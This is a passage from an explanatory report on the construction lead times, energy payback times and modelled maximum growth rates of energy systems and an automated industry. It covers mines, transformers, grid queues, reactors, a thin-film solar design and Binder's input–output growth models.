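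Lithium mines can open much sooner. Pilgangoora in Western Australia began production in 2018, about four years after its owner acquired the project, though geologists already knew of the deposit. Projects that extract lithium from salty groundwater take longer to start producing because the water usually takes a year or more to evaporate in the sun. Expanding an existing mine of any kind is generally quicker than opening a new one, since the company has already explored the ore and built roads and power lines.

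### Factories

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the best-known example of fast construction. Tesla put up the building in 168 working days, or about eight months, after receiving its permits. It began work in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. That count excludes the negotiations over land and permits, and the factory made a car that Tesla already produced in California.

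Construction times for energy equipment factories vary more. A plant that assembles solar panels can open within a year, while one that purifies silicon is a large chemical works and typically takes one to three years. The industry already has far more panel factories than it needs, so neither kind of plant is limiting the growth of solar power now. Factories for high-voltage cable take three to four years, according to the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), and a shortage of skilled workers can delay them further.

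Battery plants can be slow to reach full output after they open. Tesla's Nevada plant began making battery cells in January 2017, about two and a half years after construction started. The Swedish company Northvolt produced its first cell in December 2021, but its factory was still far below its planned output when the company went bankrupt in 2025. Making cells with few defects takes practice, so building a plant faster does not remove this delay.

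### Transformers and power lines

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter local networks. Manufacturers design each large transformer for a particular site. In 2010, American buyers waited 5 to 16 months for one (ReliaMag, *The Aging Transformer Fleet*). The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024 (Wood Mackenzie, *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*). By the second quarter of 2025, it was 128 weeks, and 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid (Wood Mackenzie, *Mind the gap*).

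Most of the extra time is spent queueing. If making and delivering a transformer still takes 5 to 16 months, the queue takes up about half to five-sixths of a 128-week wait (author's calculation). American demand for power-station transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine, and factories could not keep up. One American factory quoted a five-year wait, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, which advises the US president. Manufacturers are expanding, but some told the IEA they were unsure how long the demand would last.

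Power lines show the largest differences between countries. The IEA gives these figures:

| | Time to develop a major line | Lines built in the past decade | Growth of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.5 years | more than 500,000 km | no figure |
| India | 3 years | nearly 180,000 km | 70% |
| Brazil | no figure | more than 100,000 km | 50% |
| Europe and the United States | 8 years | 130,000 km in all advanced economies | 9% |

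The IEA identifies permitting as the main cause of delay in building power lines, especially in advanced economies. Construction speed alone does not explain why lines take five times as long in Europe and America as in China. In an extreme case, developers proposed the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

The United States has also been building fewer lines. It added an average of 1,781 miles of high-voltage line a year in 2010–14 but only 536 in 2020–24, according to EEPower's *Transmission Line Construction Too Slow to Meet Future Demand*. These figures cover only the higher voltages, so they can't be compared directly with China's 500,000 km. Permits are only part of the explanation. American electricity demand barely grew in the 2010s, so utilities had less reason to build.

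Long transmission lines are the most likely to need a full federal environmental review. Projects that needed one made up 3.5% of new American lines between 2010 and 2020 but 26% of the added length, according to the Niskanen Center's *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting data from 2010 to 2020*. A country can therefore approve most of its lines quickly and still struggle to move power between regions.

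### Queues for a grid connection

A new power station also needs permission to connect to the grid. In the United States, the grid operator studies whether the network can take the extra power and who should pay for any upgrades, then signs an agreement with the developer. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found in *Queued Up* that the typical project completed in 2024 had applied 55 months earlier, compared with 22 months for projects completed in 2008.

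Much of the delay comes after the agreement is signed. Projects finished in 2024 took a median of 35 months from signing to operation, up from 11 months for those finished in 2007. Building a solar farm usually takes about a year, so most of those 35 months probably went on finding buyers, getting permits and waiting for equipment or new lines. In California, the typical solar project completed since 2018 took more than four years from signing to operation.

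The median wait for a grid connection fell from 5.5 years for projects completed in 2025 to 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Reforms that require larger deposits and proof of access to land have pushed many weak proposals out of the queue.

The American Public Power Association reports that American grid-connection queues held 2,061 GW of power stations and storage at the end of 2025, but most of it will never be built. Of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Some withdrew because the wait was too long or the upgrades cost too much, but others had never been serious about building. The size of the queue is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity would be built if connecting to the grid were quicker and cheaper.

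Texas is faster because it connects new plants without first requiring upgrades to the wider network, an approach known as "connect and manage". When lines are full, it orders some of these plants to reduce output, so their owners sometimes cannot sell all their power. Since 2010, projects in Texas have taken an average of about 23 months to get an agreement, compared with about 35 months for a similar kind of connection elsewhere.

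### Nuclear reactors

Statistics on reactors usually count from the first pour of concrete to the first electricity, so they leave out planning and licensing. The median for reactors completed by March 2023 was 6.3 years, according to RPMA Networks. Inzonex lists these averages by country, from a small open dataset:

| Country | Average build time | Reactors in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.1 years | 16 |
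| Canada | 6.0 years | 6 |
| France | 6.1 years | 21 |
| South Korea | 6.2 years | 6 |
| China | 6.4 years | 15 |

The samples leave out many reactors, including most of China's, so the exact order of countries is unreliable. Japan's lead is real, though, and its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor took only 39 months to build in the 1990s.

Countries build fastest when experienced crews repeat a design, and they can lose that ability. France had not started a reactor for more than a decade when it began its latest, Flamanville 3, which took 17 years to build. Of the three reactors that joined the grid in 2025, China's took 62 months to build and India's took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). That report links China's speed to building standard designs in series.

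The number of reactor projects matters more at present than how long each one takes, because long construction times do not in themselves limit how many reactors the world can build at once. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China. At that rate, building 100 TW of capacity from one-gigawatt reactors would take about 9,000 years, even if none ever closed (author's calculation).

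### What a two-year delay costs

If an industry doubles every T years, a delay of d years multiplies its output on any given date by:

2^(−d/T)

A two-year delay leaves an industry that doubles every year at a quarter of its planned size, and one that doubles every 35 years, or grows 2% a year, at 96%. Both industries reach each milestone two years late, but the slower one can make up the shortfall by expanding 4%, while the faster one would have to quadruple.

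An industry can avoid being late by starting projects earlier, but this gets much more expensive as growth speeds up. Delay also slows growth if each round of expansion has to finish before the next can begin, as when solar power runs the factories that make more panels. The growth rate r then satisfies r = a × e^(−rL), where a is the growth rate without delay and L is the length of the delay.

| Effect of a two-year delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 35 years |
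|---|---|---|
| Output on a given date, compared with no delay | 25% | 96% |
| Capacity under construction, if projects start early enough to avoid the loss | 3 times what is operating | 4% of what is operating |
| Doubling time, if the delay applies to every round of expansion | 2 years | 36.4 years |
| Time from 20 TW to 10 PW with that doubling time | 18 years instead of 9 | 326 years instead of 314 |

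*Author's calculations, ignoring equipment that wears out.*

Fast growth also makes it harder to know what to build. Solar capacity has doubled about every two and a half years since 2010. If that continued, it would be 128 times larger by the time a copper deposit discovered today started producing, 17.5 years from now. In an economy growing at 2% a year, demand would be only 41% larger by then (author's calculations). A mining company would have to invest before most of its customers existed, and would lose heavily if growth stopped.

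Slow grid construction already delays some renewables projects. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a renewables project usually needs one to five years from planning to completion, while the new lines and other grid equipment that serve it often need 5 to 15. In 2024 the agency counted 1,650 GW of wind and solar projects worldwide that were at an advanced stage of development but waiting for a grid connection.

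### Which delays could be shorter

| Step | Typical time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and studying a copper deposit | 12 years | More drilling at once, though geologists need early results to decide where to drill next |
| Permits for an American mine | 7–10 years | Policy |
| Raising money for a mine | months to several years | Money, or a guaranteed buyer |
| Queueing for a large transformer | 1–2 years | More factories and trained workers |
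| Getting an American grid agreement | more than 3 years | Policy, more staff and better software |
| Building a reactor | 5–6 years | Repeating one design with the same crews |
| Evaporating lithium brine | 1–2 years | A different chemical process |
| Concrete reaching its design strength | about 4 weeks | A different mix, within limits |

*The transformer, finance, brine and concrete entries are the author's estimates.*

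Few of the long delays come from chemistry or curing. Concrete hardens in weeks, and manufacturers can oven-dry a transformer's insulation in days or weeks. Geology can cause longer delays. The Resolution deposit is about a kilometre underground, so the mine will take longer than usual to build even with every permit.

More money would do most to shorten queues for equipment, which come mainly from a shortage of factories and workers. But a new factory takes years to build, and its workers need training. The IEA estimates that the world's grids employ about 8 million people and will need another 1.5 million by 2030 under current policies. A sudden increase in spending might therefore raise prices for several years before it raised output much.

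Governments could shorten permitting by changing the rules, but the rules often protect something. In June 2025, Ecuador approved the Loma Larga gold mine, near an important source of water. Farmers, Indigenous groups and local officials protested, and the government revoked the licence four months later. A faster process would have brought the mine closer to opening, to the detriment of people who had good reason to object. Other delays protect very little. Governments could hire more staff, for example, so that applications don't sit unread for a year.

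### If energy came first

All these records come from economies in which energy competes with everything else people want, so they cannot show how quickly a society would build if energy were its overriding priority. Such a society could order equipment before approving a site, build spare factories in advance and move workers from other industries.

Construction during the Second World War gives some idea of how quickly a reactor can be built. American engineers began building the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, in October 1943 and started it up in September 1944, even though it was the world's first full-scale reactor. But it made plutonium for bombs rather than electricity, and it had no containment building of the kind modern power reactors use. The government is still cleaning up the site's radioactive waste.

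The fastest projects may also be a poor guide to what a whole economy could do. Tesla could hire builders and buy steel in Shanghai because it needed only a small share of what China's construction industry could supply. If every company tried to build at that speed, they would compete for the same cranes, electricians and transformers. An economy devoted to energy might build each project faster than the records suggest, but still have to wait for supplier industries to grow.

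## Energy payback and how fast a power system can copy itself

A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. This limits how fast the system can grow on its own output. Today's solar panels take about a year, so a solar industry running entirely on its own panels could double every eight months at best. A lightweight design that nobody has built might deliver the energy used to build it in about ten days and double in a little over two weeks.

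### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar fleet delivers power P and has a payback time of T years. Each new watt of capacity then costs T watt-years of energy. If the fleet grows at rate g, its builders add gP watts a year, which takes energy at a rate of g × P × T. Dividing by the fleet's output P gives the share it spends on its own growth:

share = g × T

With an energy payback time of one year and growth of 25% a year, a quarter of the output goes into building new panels and three-quarters is left for other uses. The share that goes into new panels is the growth rate, g, multiplied by the payback time, T. It can't exceed 100% unless energy comes from outside, so g can't exceed 1/T. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore ln(2) × T, or about 0.7 times the payback time.

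| Payback time | Share at 2% growth | Share at 25% growth | Share when doubling every year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.05% | 0.7% | 2% | 7 days |
| 6 months | 1% | 13% | 35% | 4 months |
| 1 year | 2% | 25% | 69% | 8 months |
| 1.6 years | 3% | 40% | 111% | 13 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 125% | 347% | 3.5 years |

*Author's calculations, treating growth as continuous and ignoring worn-out equipment. Shares above 100% need outside energy.*

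Around 2008, the solar industry used 75% more energy making and installing panels than its panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Michael Dale, one of the Stanford researchers behind that finding, told the market-research firm Industrial Info Resources that the industry was doubling every two years or less, so it kept installing new panels before the old ones had repaid their energy. At that growth rate, a 75% deficit implies a payback time of five years at most (author's calculation).

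Other power stations covered the deficit, and Dale and Sally Benson concluded that solar probably became a net producer in 2012. A small industry can therefore grow faster than the limit for years by drawing on a much larger energy supply, but an industry that supplies most of the world's energy has no larger supply to draw on.

### How long solar panels take

Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the energy payback time of photovoltaic systems at about one year, depending on location. The international programme IEA PVPS also found a payback time of approximately one year for a system on a European home, according to pv magazine India's *IEA PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment* (2024). Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, describe that system as 3 kWp of rooftop panels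 generating 975 kilowatt-hours per kWp a year. The assessment includes the cabling, mounting, inverter and installation, but does not list storage.

These figures credit a panel with the fuel that other power stations would have burned to make the same electricity. A year's output of 975 kilowatt-hours is 3.5 gigajoules (GJ, 10^9 joules) of electricity, but about 10 GJ of fuel at a typical efficiency of 35%. Real factories use both electricity and heat from fuel, and whether the credit is fair depends on the mix. If they used only electricity, the same conversion would apply to the energy used to make the panel and the energy it produces, so it would cancel out and the payback would stay at one year. If they used only heat from fuel, and electricity had to replace it joule for joule, the payback would be nearly three years (author's calculations).

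The conversion also affects comparisons between countries. In 2021 the German solar institute Fraunhofer ISE gave payback times of 1 to 1.3 years for Chinese-made rooftop panels in Europe and 0.44 years in India. Stronger sunshine explains much of the difference. Some of it probably comes from India's less efficient power stations, which burn more fuel per unit of electricity, so each unit of solar electricity is counted as replacing more fuel.

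A 2026 series of essays on automated industry, the source of the thin solar design earlier, avoids the conversion by counting delivered electricity. It uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It estimates that solar power would have a payback time of about 1.6 years if robots did the work, factories ran at emergency levels and electricity replaced fossil fuels. This is within the one-to-three-year range above.

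The data on the panels themselves are fairly good. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) combines 83 factory assessments, covering about 29% of the world's capacity to make solar-grade silicon but only 9% of its capacity to make panels. The factories supplied French solar tenders, which favour low-carbon products, so they may use less energy than average. The data on some mounting structures and on lithium-ion batteries come from older editions, so the figures are least certain for the parts around the panel, which matter most in the dispute over storage.

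### Wind, nuclear and fossil plants

Studies of modern wind turbines usually give energy payback times of six months to a year. Comparisons with fuel-burning plants are harder because a coal plant needs energy for mining throughout its life, while a solar panel needs nearly all its energy at the start. Many researchers therefore compare lifetime energy return, which is the energy a plant delivers over its life divided by the energy put into it.

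According to a passage quoted by the blogger Richard Carrier, Daniel Weißbach and colleagues found in 2013 that nuclear, hydro, coal and gas plants, listed from highest return to lowest, produced roughly ten times as much energy per unit of energy invested as solar and wind. They assumed German weather and older panels, and counted the energy needed for storage against solar and wind. They found that nuclear plants returned about 75 times the energy invested over a 60-year life, which implies a payback time of roughly ten months (author's calculation).

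A power source with a high lifetime energy return can still grow slowly. Reactors take five or six years to build, so builders might use the construction energy an average of three years before a reactor starts. With a ten-month energy payback, a nuclear fleet that powers its own expansion could double no faster than every 1.8 years. A solar fleet with a one-year payback and a six-month lead time could double in about a year (author's calculations).

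Plants that burn fuel need relatively little energy up front. In the American accounts, the existing power sector has a payback time of about 30 days and oil and gas extraction about 41 days. Payback times that short would allow very fast growth, but only while the fuel lasts.

### How much does storage add?

Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, calculated how solar power's lifetime return falls as the accounts include more of the electricity system:

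| What the accounts include | Energy return |
|---|---|
| Rooftop panels as installed | 18.6–20.4 |
| Plus replacement inverters, upkeep and a stronger grid | 14.6–16.0 |
| Solar fleet with 1 hour of batteries | 7.1–12.5 |
| Solar fleet with seasonal hydrogen storage | 3.4–7.7 |
| Solar fleet with 24 hours of batteries | 0.7–2.3 |

*The last three rows also cover ground-mounted and mountain systems.*

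A system with a return below 1 delivers less energy than it requires. Beck cites earlier work suggesting that an industrial society needs a return of at least 7 to 10, so the returns in the last two rows would be a serious problem if they were correct.

The 24-hour figure depends on an unusually large battery. Beck's results match a battery that can supply the panels' full-sun rating for 24 hours, which is about eight days of their average output. On the same assumptions, a battery holding one day of average output would give a return of about 4 to 8 (author's calculations). Beck also assumes that each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity takes 300 to 700 kilowatt-hours of primary energy to make, and divides electricity by that primary energy without converting the two to a common basis, which lowers the return further. Beck's figure of about 6 GJ per kWp for a rooftop system raises the return,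 since recent assessments that include more of the supply chain give 13.6 to 14.8 GJ.

Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014) asked in *Can we afford storage?* how much storage an industry could build while growing. They considered storage of up to three days of average output, according to the trade magazine Wind Systems. Eco-Business' *Wind farms can provide society a surplus of reliable clean energy* reports that most kinds of solar panel could support no more than 24 hours of storage, even with pumped hydropower providing half of it, and that single-crystal silicon could support none.

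That verdict is out of date because solar capacity was then growing by 60% a year, whereas Philipps and Warmuth now put market growth at about 27%. At 27%, an industry could have a total energy payback time of nearly four years, including storage, before it became a net consumer of energy (author's calculation). Diesendorf and Wiedmann (2020), in *Implications of Trends in Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)*, also challenged the assumptions and data behind very low EROI estimates for renewable power.

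Seasonal storage is the stronger part of Beck's case. Beck cites a Royal Society estimate that a highly renewable British system would need more than 100 terawatt-hours of storage, about a third of the country's yearly electricity use. A solar industry in a sunny desert could avoid much of the need for storage by slowing its factories in winter, but British hospitals and households could not.

### The energy needed to make panels

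Goldschmidt and colleagues, whose scenarios for silver and glass appear above, estimated that making solar panels took 20 GJ of primary energy per kWp in 2010. If that had never improved, making the panels in their fast scenario would take 58.7 exajoules a year by 2049, about a tenth of the world's energy supply.

The energy needed per panel has fallen by 12% to 14% with each doubling of capacity. If such learning continued, the totals for 2100 would be much lower, even though the industry would be far larger:

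| Learning rate | Slow scenario, 80 TWp in 2100 | Fast scenario, 170 TWp in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.6 exajoules a year | 39.8 |
| 12% | 18.1 | 29.8 |
| 14% | 13.8 | 22.1 |

Whether the industry could power itself also depends on learning. Without learning, making panels in the fast scenario would take 24% more energy in 2035 than all solar panels would generate that year. With learning, it would take between 4% and 11% of solar output after 2080, depending on the scenario. That is comparable to coal, where plants use 4% to 10% of their own electricity and mining takes another 2.5% to 5%. The solar figures compare primary energy used with electricity generated, so they probably overstate solar's needs.

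Progress may have been slower than the learning curve implies. If the energy needed to make a system fell by 10% to 14% per doubling, a new one should now take about 8 to 10 GJ per kWp (author's calculation), compared with the 13.6 to 14.8 GJ that Beck cites. But the studies may cover different parts of the supply chain, and some of their data are several years old.

Goldschmidt and colleagues expect further savings from thinner silicon wafers and better cells. Purifying silicon and growing crystals takes about three-quarters of the energy needed to make a panel. Panels with two perovskite layers need no silicon, and they estimate that such systems could take as little as 2.8 GJ per kWp to build. At that rate, building the 550 TWp needed for an average output of 100 TW would take about two and a half years of today's world energy supply, compared with nearly 13 years at 14 GJ per kWp (author's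 calculations).

### The least energy a material can take

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a material. For example, iron ore is a compound of iron and oxygen, and separating them takes energy however good the process is. Chemists calculate this minimum from the difference in Gibbs free energy between the raw materials and the product. Gibbs free energy is the part of a substance's energy that can do useful work.

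| Material | Energy used today, MJ per kg | Thermodynamic minimum, MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

*Figures used in the thin solar design. A megajoule (MJ) is 10^6 joules.*

The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero because its usual ores contain sulphur, which releases more energy as it oxidises than separating the metal requires. In practice, nearly all the energy used goes into handling the ore, so the chemical minimum gives little indication of how far copper's energy use could fall.

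The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. The remaining gap looks larger in the table because today's figures include energy lost in power stations. Since the energy needed per kilogram can't fall very far, the main way to shorten the payback time is to use less material.

### A system that repays its energy in ten days

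The thin design takes this approach to an extreme. Its panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams, little more than office paper. The film has two perovskite layers, each half a micrometre thick, between plastic sheets and thin aluminium oxide barriers that keep out water. About half the energy needed to make the film goes into the plastic, and nearly a third goes into the barriers.

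A square metre of film takes 4.08 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it repays that energy in 28 hours. The copper cables and converters add about 13 hours. A system at that site with no storage would have a payback time of 1.7 days.

Storage and long-distance transmission account for most of the rest. The iron-air batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, then let it react with air to release electricity. Making them takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule they can deliver, and the largest part goes into the first conversion of ore into metal. They return only about 55% of the electricity used to charge them, so the system also needs extra panels. Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power 1,000 km.

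| Part of the system | Payback with today's processes | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

*Author's conversions from energy per watt.*

Using the power on site would cut the total to 4.3 days, while sending it 3,000 km would raise it to 28 days. At 1,000 km, batteries shorten the payback from 12.3 days to 10.4. Without them, the line would have to carry a surge of power at noon and nothing at night, which takes about two and a half times as much conductor.

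Despite its short energy payback time, the film returns only a little more energy over its life than ordinary panels, relative to the energy used to make it. A system that takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it and lasts a year returns that energy about 35 times, while a silicon panel that takes a year and lasts 30 years returns it about 30 times (author's calculation). The film's advantage is that it returns the energy sooner, which matters only to a fast-growing industry.

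### Adding factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling time of about a week, but that ignores the energy needed to build the factories. In a slow-growing economy, a factory spreads that energy over decades of output. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new, so each product has to carry more of the cost. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

T(g) = T₀ + B × g

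T₀, the energy payback time excluding the energy needed to build the factories, is 10.4 days. B measures that factory energy and is 154 days squared for this design. Growth reaches its limit when g × T(g) = 1, where g is the growth rate and T(g) is the payback time at that rate. The limit is 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Aluminium smelting contributes most to B. One smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build (a terajoule is 10^12 joules) and makes aluminium embodying about 62 terajoules a year, so in 16 days it processes as much energy as it took to build. The designer used Anthropic's Claude models to size the lightest workable plant for each of 36 processes. Most were one to six times lighter than today's equivalents, but the delivery fleet was 19 times lighter because its vehicles would run around the clock. If factories were as energy-intensive as today's, the system would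 take 32 days to double.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further, from 13 days to 16. Refining copper takes about a week, a new panel field produces no power until sunrise, and most factories take two or three weeks to build. The equivalent limit for today's solar sector, with its 1.6-year payback, is about 13 months.

### What would have to work

Such a light film would take only about 16 MJ per kWp to make, or 24 MJ with cables and converters. This is less than a hundredth of Goldschmidt and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 GJ per kWp for a complete perovskite system. At 2.8 GJ, the payback time at the same sunny site would be about 200 days, even before counting batteries or long power lines (author's calculations). The film has no glass, frame or mounting structure, and two 2-millimetre sheets of glass would weigh 100 times as much as the film. Much of the result therefore depends on leaving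 out the parts that protect today's panels, and nobody has shown that the film can survive a year on the ground in wind, hail and dust.

The batteries are just as important. If their barely tested catalyst failed, using a simpler one would lower their efficiency to about 50%. Replacing the iron-air batteries with lithium-ion ones would lengthen the payback from ten days to between five months and a year, based on Beck's figures for manufacturing energy (author's calculation). The batteries also hold only about 12 hours of output, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week.

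Durability matters less during rapid growth than after growth stops. In a fleet that doubles every 16 days, so few panels are old that a film lasting three months would reduce output by only about 2%. Once growth stopped, replacing everything every three months would take 11% of output, compared with 3% for equipment that lasted a year (author's calculations).

The delays are probably the most optimistic assumption, because they apply to factories on neighbouring sites with plentiful robots, no queues and no permits. If the energy had to go into materials and equipment two years before the system produced any power, the doubling time would be just over five months, even without counting the factories (author's calculation). Most of the recorded times for mines and power lines in the previous section are longer than two years.

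### Replacing everything every year

A 100 TW system would need about 2.8 TW to replace its equipment as it wears out. That is more than a tenth of humanity's present energy use but a small share of the system's output. The material flow would be much harder to manage than the energy demand. About 5 billion tonnes of equipment would wear out each year, a third of the mass of coal, oil and gas that people now extract annually. This would include nearly 400 million tonnes of film, roughly equal to the world's annual plastic production (author's calculations).

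The film would also contain lead, about 6 million tonnes at 100 TW. Lead perovskites break down in water, so torn film could contaminate soil and streams. The design's energy budget covers transport and installation but not collecting old film, separating its layers or cleaning up film that blows away. Recycling metals such as aluminium might save energy, but recovering thin coatings from millions of square kilometres of dirty plastic could use more energy than it saved.

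Longer-lived equipment would reduce this waste once growth stopped, especially in the batteries, towers and power lines, which make up most of the mass.

### Why the energy limit is not a forecast

The 13-day limit assumes that the system uses all its output to copy itself. If half the power went to other users, the doubling time would rise to 21 days (author's calculation). More importantly, a fast-growing energy supply also needs robots, vehicles, computer chips and machine tools, whose supply chains are longer and harder to model. In the American accounts, making energy free would raise the whole economy's maximum growth rate by only about 30%, because machinery would then limit growth.

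Fast copying is physically possible. Some algae and cyanobacteria double every few hours in good conditions, using sunlight and simple nutrients. But they do not generate electricity or send power across a continent, and those tasks account for most of the thin design's payback time.

Doubling every 16 days also could not continue for long on Earth. Starting from solar power's present output of about 0.4 TW, the system would use up known caesium reserves in about four months and cover all the world's land in under eight months (author's calculations).

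## Growth models for automated industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated that physical output could double every one to two years with today's production methods if machines did all the work and owners reinvested everything they made. His calculation appears in the same essay series as the thin solar design. The energy payback time limits how fast a power system can copy itself, and Binder's models add the steel mills, machine tools and robots needed to do the copying. Nobody has automated a whole economy, so the results are maximum rates under assumed conditions. Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

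### Why workers limit growth today

New factories need workers, and the number of workers grows slowly, so each extra factory is worth less than the last. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, an economy cannot accumulate human labour but could accumulate machines that do the same work, such as robots made in factories. The economy could then grow by building more robots as well as more factories, even if nobody invented anything new. Epoch AI considers this good evidence for faster growth, but warns that other bottlenecks may already exist or may appear soon after automation.

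Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot would cost $30,000, about as much as a car. If it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Computing costs are much less certain. Binder assumes that one $425,000 server could do the thinking for about 130 workers, but this depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

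### A two-industry example

Binder's method combines input–output tables of what industries buy from one another, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, with records of how much equipment each industry holds. The simplest version has two industries, one making materials and the other making machines, including robots:

| For each unit of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
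|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Machines held | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines worn out each year | 0.15 | 0.05 |

*Invented figures.*

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of materials and 200 machines a year. The materials industry uses 20 units of materials and the machine industry uses 80, so no materials are left over. The two industries have 250 machines in total, of which 25 wear out each year. That leaves 175 of the 200 new machines for expansion, so the economy grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 12 months.

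No other mix can sustain faster growth. If the economy devoted a larger share of its output to machines, it would run out of materials. If it started with 100 units of each product, it would leave 40 units of materials unused and grow at only 40% at first. An economy that now makes mostly consumer goods would therefore have to build up its machine industry first. Consumption also slows growth. If people took half of the 175 spare machines as cars and appliances, growth would fall to 35% and doubling would take two years.

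For hundreds of industries, the same balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output, A is the goods used up per unit of output, D is the equipment worn out and B is the equipment held. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find g, the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together.

### What the American accounts imply

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied this method to 398 American industries, using 2017 accounts. The table adds one complication at a time. Running around the clock means staffing industries as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance.

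| Assumption added | Doubling time, running around the clock | Doubling time, today's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour, at a cost | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Equipment takes one month to enter service, buildings six | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 3.0 |

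*Author's conversions from Binder's growth rates.*

The last row is based on a higher saving rate than today's. That rate comes from a standard economic model of how people weigh present against future consumption, in which they reinvest about half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. If they reinvested a fifth, doubling would take about six years even with plants running around the clock (author's calculations). Binder's later article gives a doubling time of 20 months when owners reinvest half of output, but that figure seems to leave out delays and rising extraction costs, so the 2.2-year estimate is more complete.

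The American figures are not unusual. In a simpler model with free labour, doubling times ranged from 1.0 year in Finland and France to 1.8 years in Germany, after Binder excluded distorted data for Britain and Ireland. But this comparison uses the same method with fewer industries, so it cannot reveal a flaw in the method.

The cost of machine labour matters more than Binder's later article suggests. According to the article, making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not significantly affect growth. In Part 1, the same change lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

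The construction times are optimistic, since mines and power lines now take years to build. A two-year delay for buildings alone would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. An average delay of five years for all equipment and buildings would lengthen it to about three years (author's calculation). Growth would still be several times faster than it has ever been in the world economy.

### Electric power slows the growth

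Most of these results assume that fossil fuels continue to supply much of the energy. That could not last, because building an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would cause catastrophic warming.

Binder therefore modelled economies running entirely on electricity, using projected costs for 2030. Ignoring delays, output doubles in 1.5 years with solar power and four hours of batteries, and in 1.4 years with nuclear power, compared with 0.9 years with fossil fuels. Economies running on solar or nuclear power grow more slowly because they need more equipment for each unit of energy. The solar doubling time is too short, because four hours of storage would not last through the night.

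With Part 1's delays, the solar economy would double in about 1.7 years if owners reinvested everything, or 3.5 years if they reinvested half (author's calculations). The first figure fits Binder's later statement that doubling times for an electric economy would be "closer to two years than one". These slower rates matter most for reaching 100 TW or more, since fossil fuels could not sustain that much power for long.

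### The first doubling takes longest

Today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow at these rates immediately. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the shift to making more machines, using 71 broader industries and requiring that consumption never fall below its present level.

Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Among the industries that growth depends on, electricity and other utilities take the longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With a 50% saving rate and a half-year construction delay, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. With a 30% saving rate and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

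Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. Most of the surplus is housing, which is occupied and of little use for building factories.

These figures are the most useful in the series for this subject because they track energy directly. Binder assumes that robots work well from the first day and that investors start building at once, which makes the modelled transition too fast. But the model also starts from the economy of 2017, which may make the transition too slow, since companies could expand machine-making considerably before full automation arrives.

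### Old methods could be faster

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimated how much faster the economy could grow if robots used existing or historical methods better suited to them. The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

The best-supported change is to remove what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5 (author's conversion). Binder is less sure about the gains from running every plant as well as the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labour with fewer machines.

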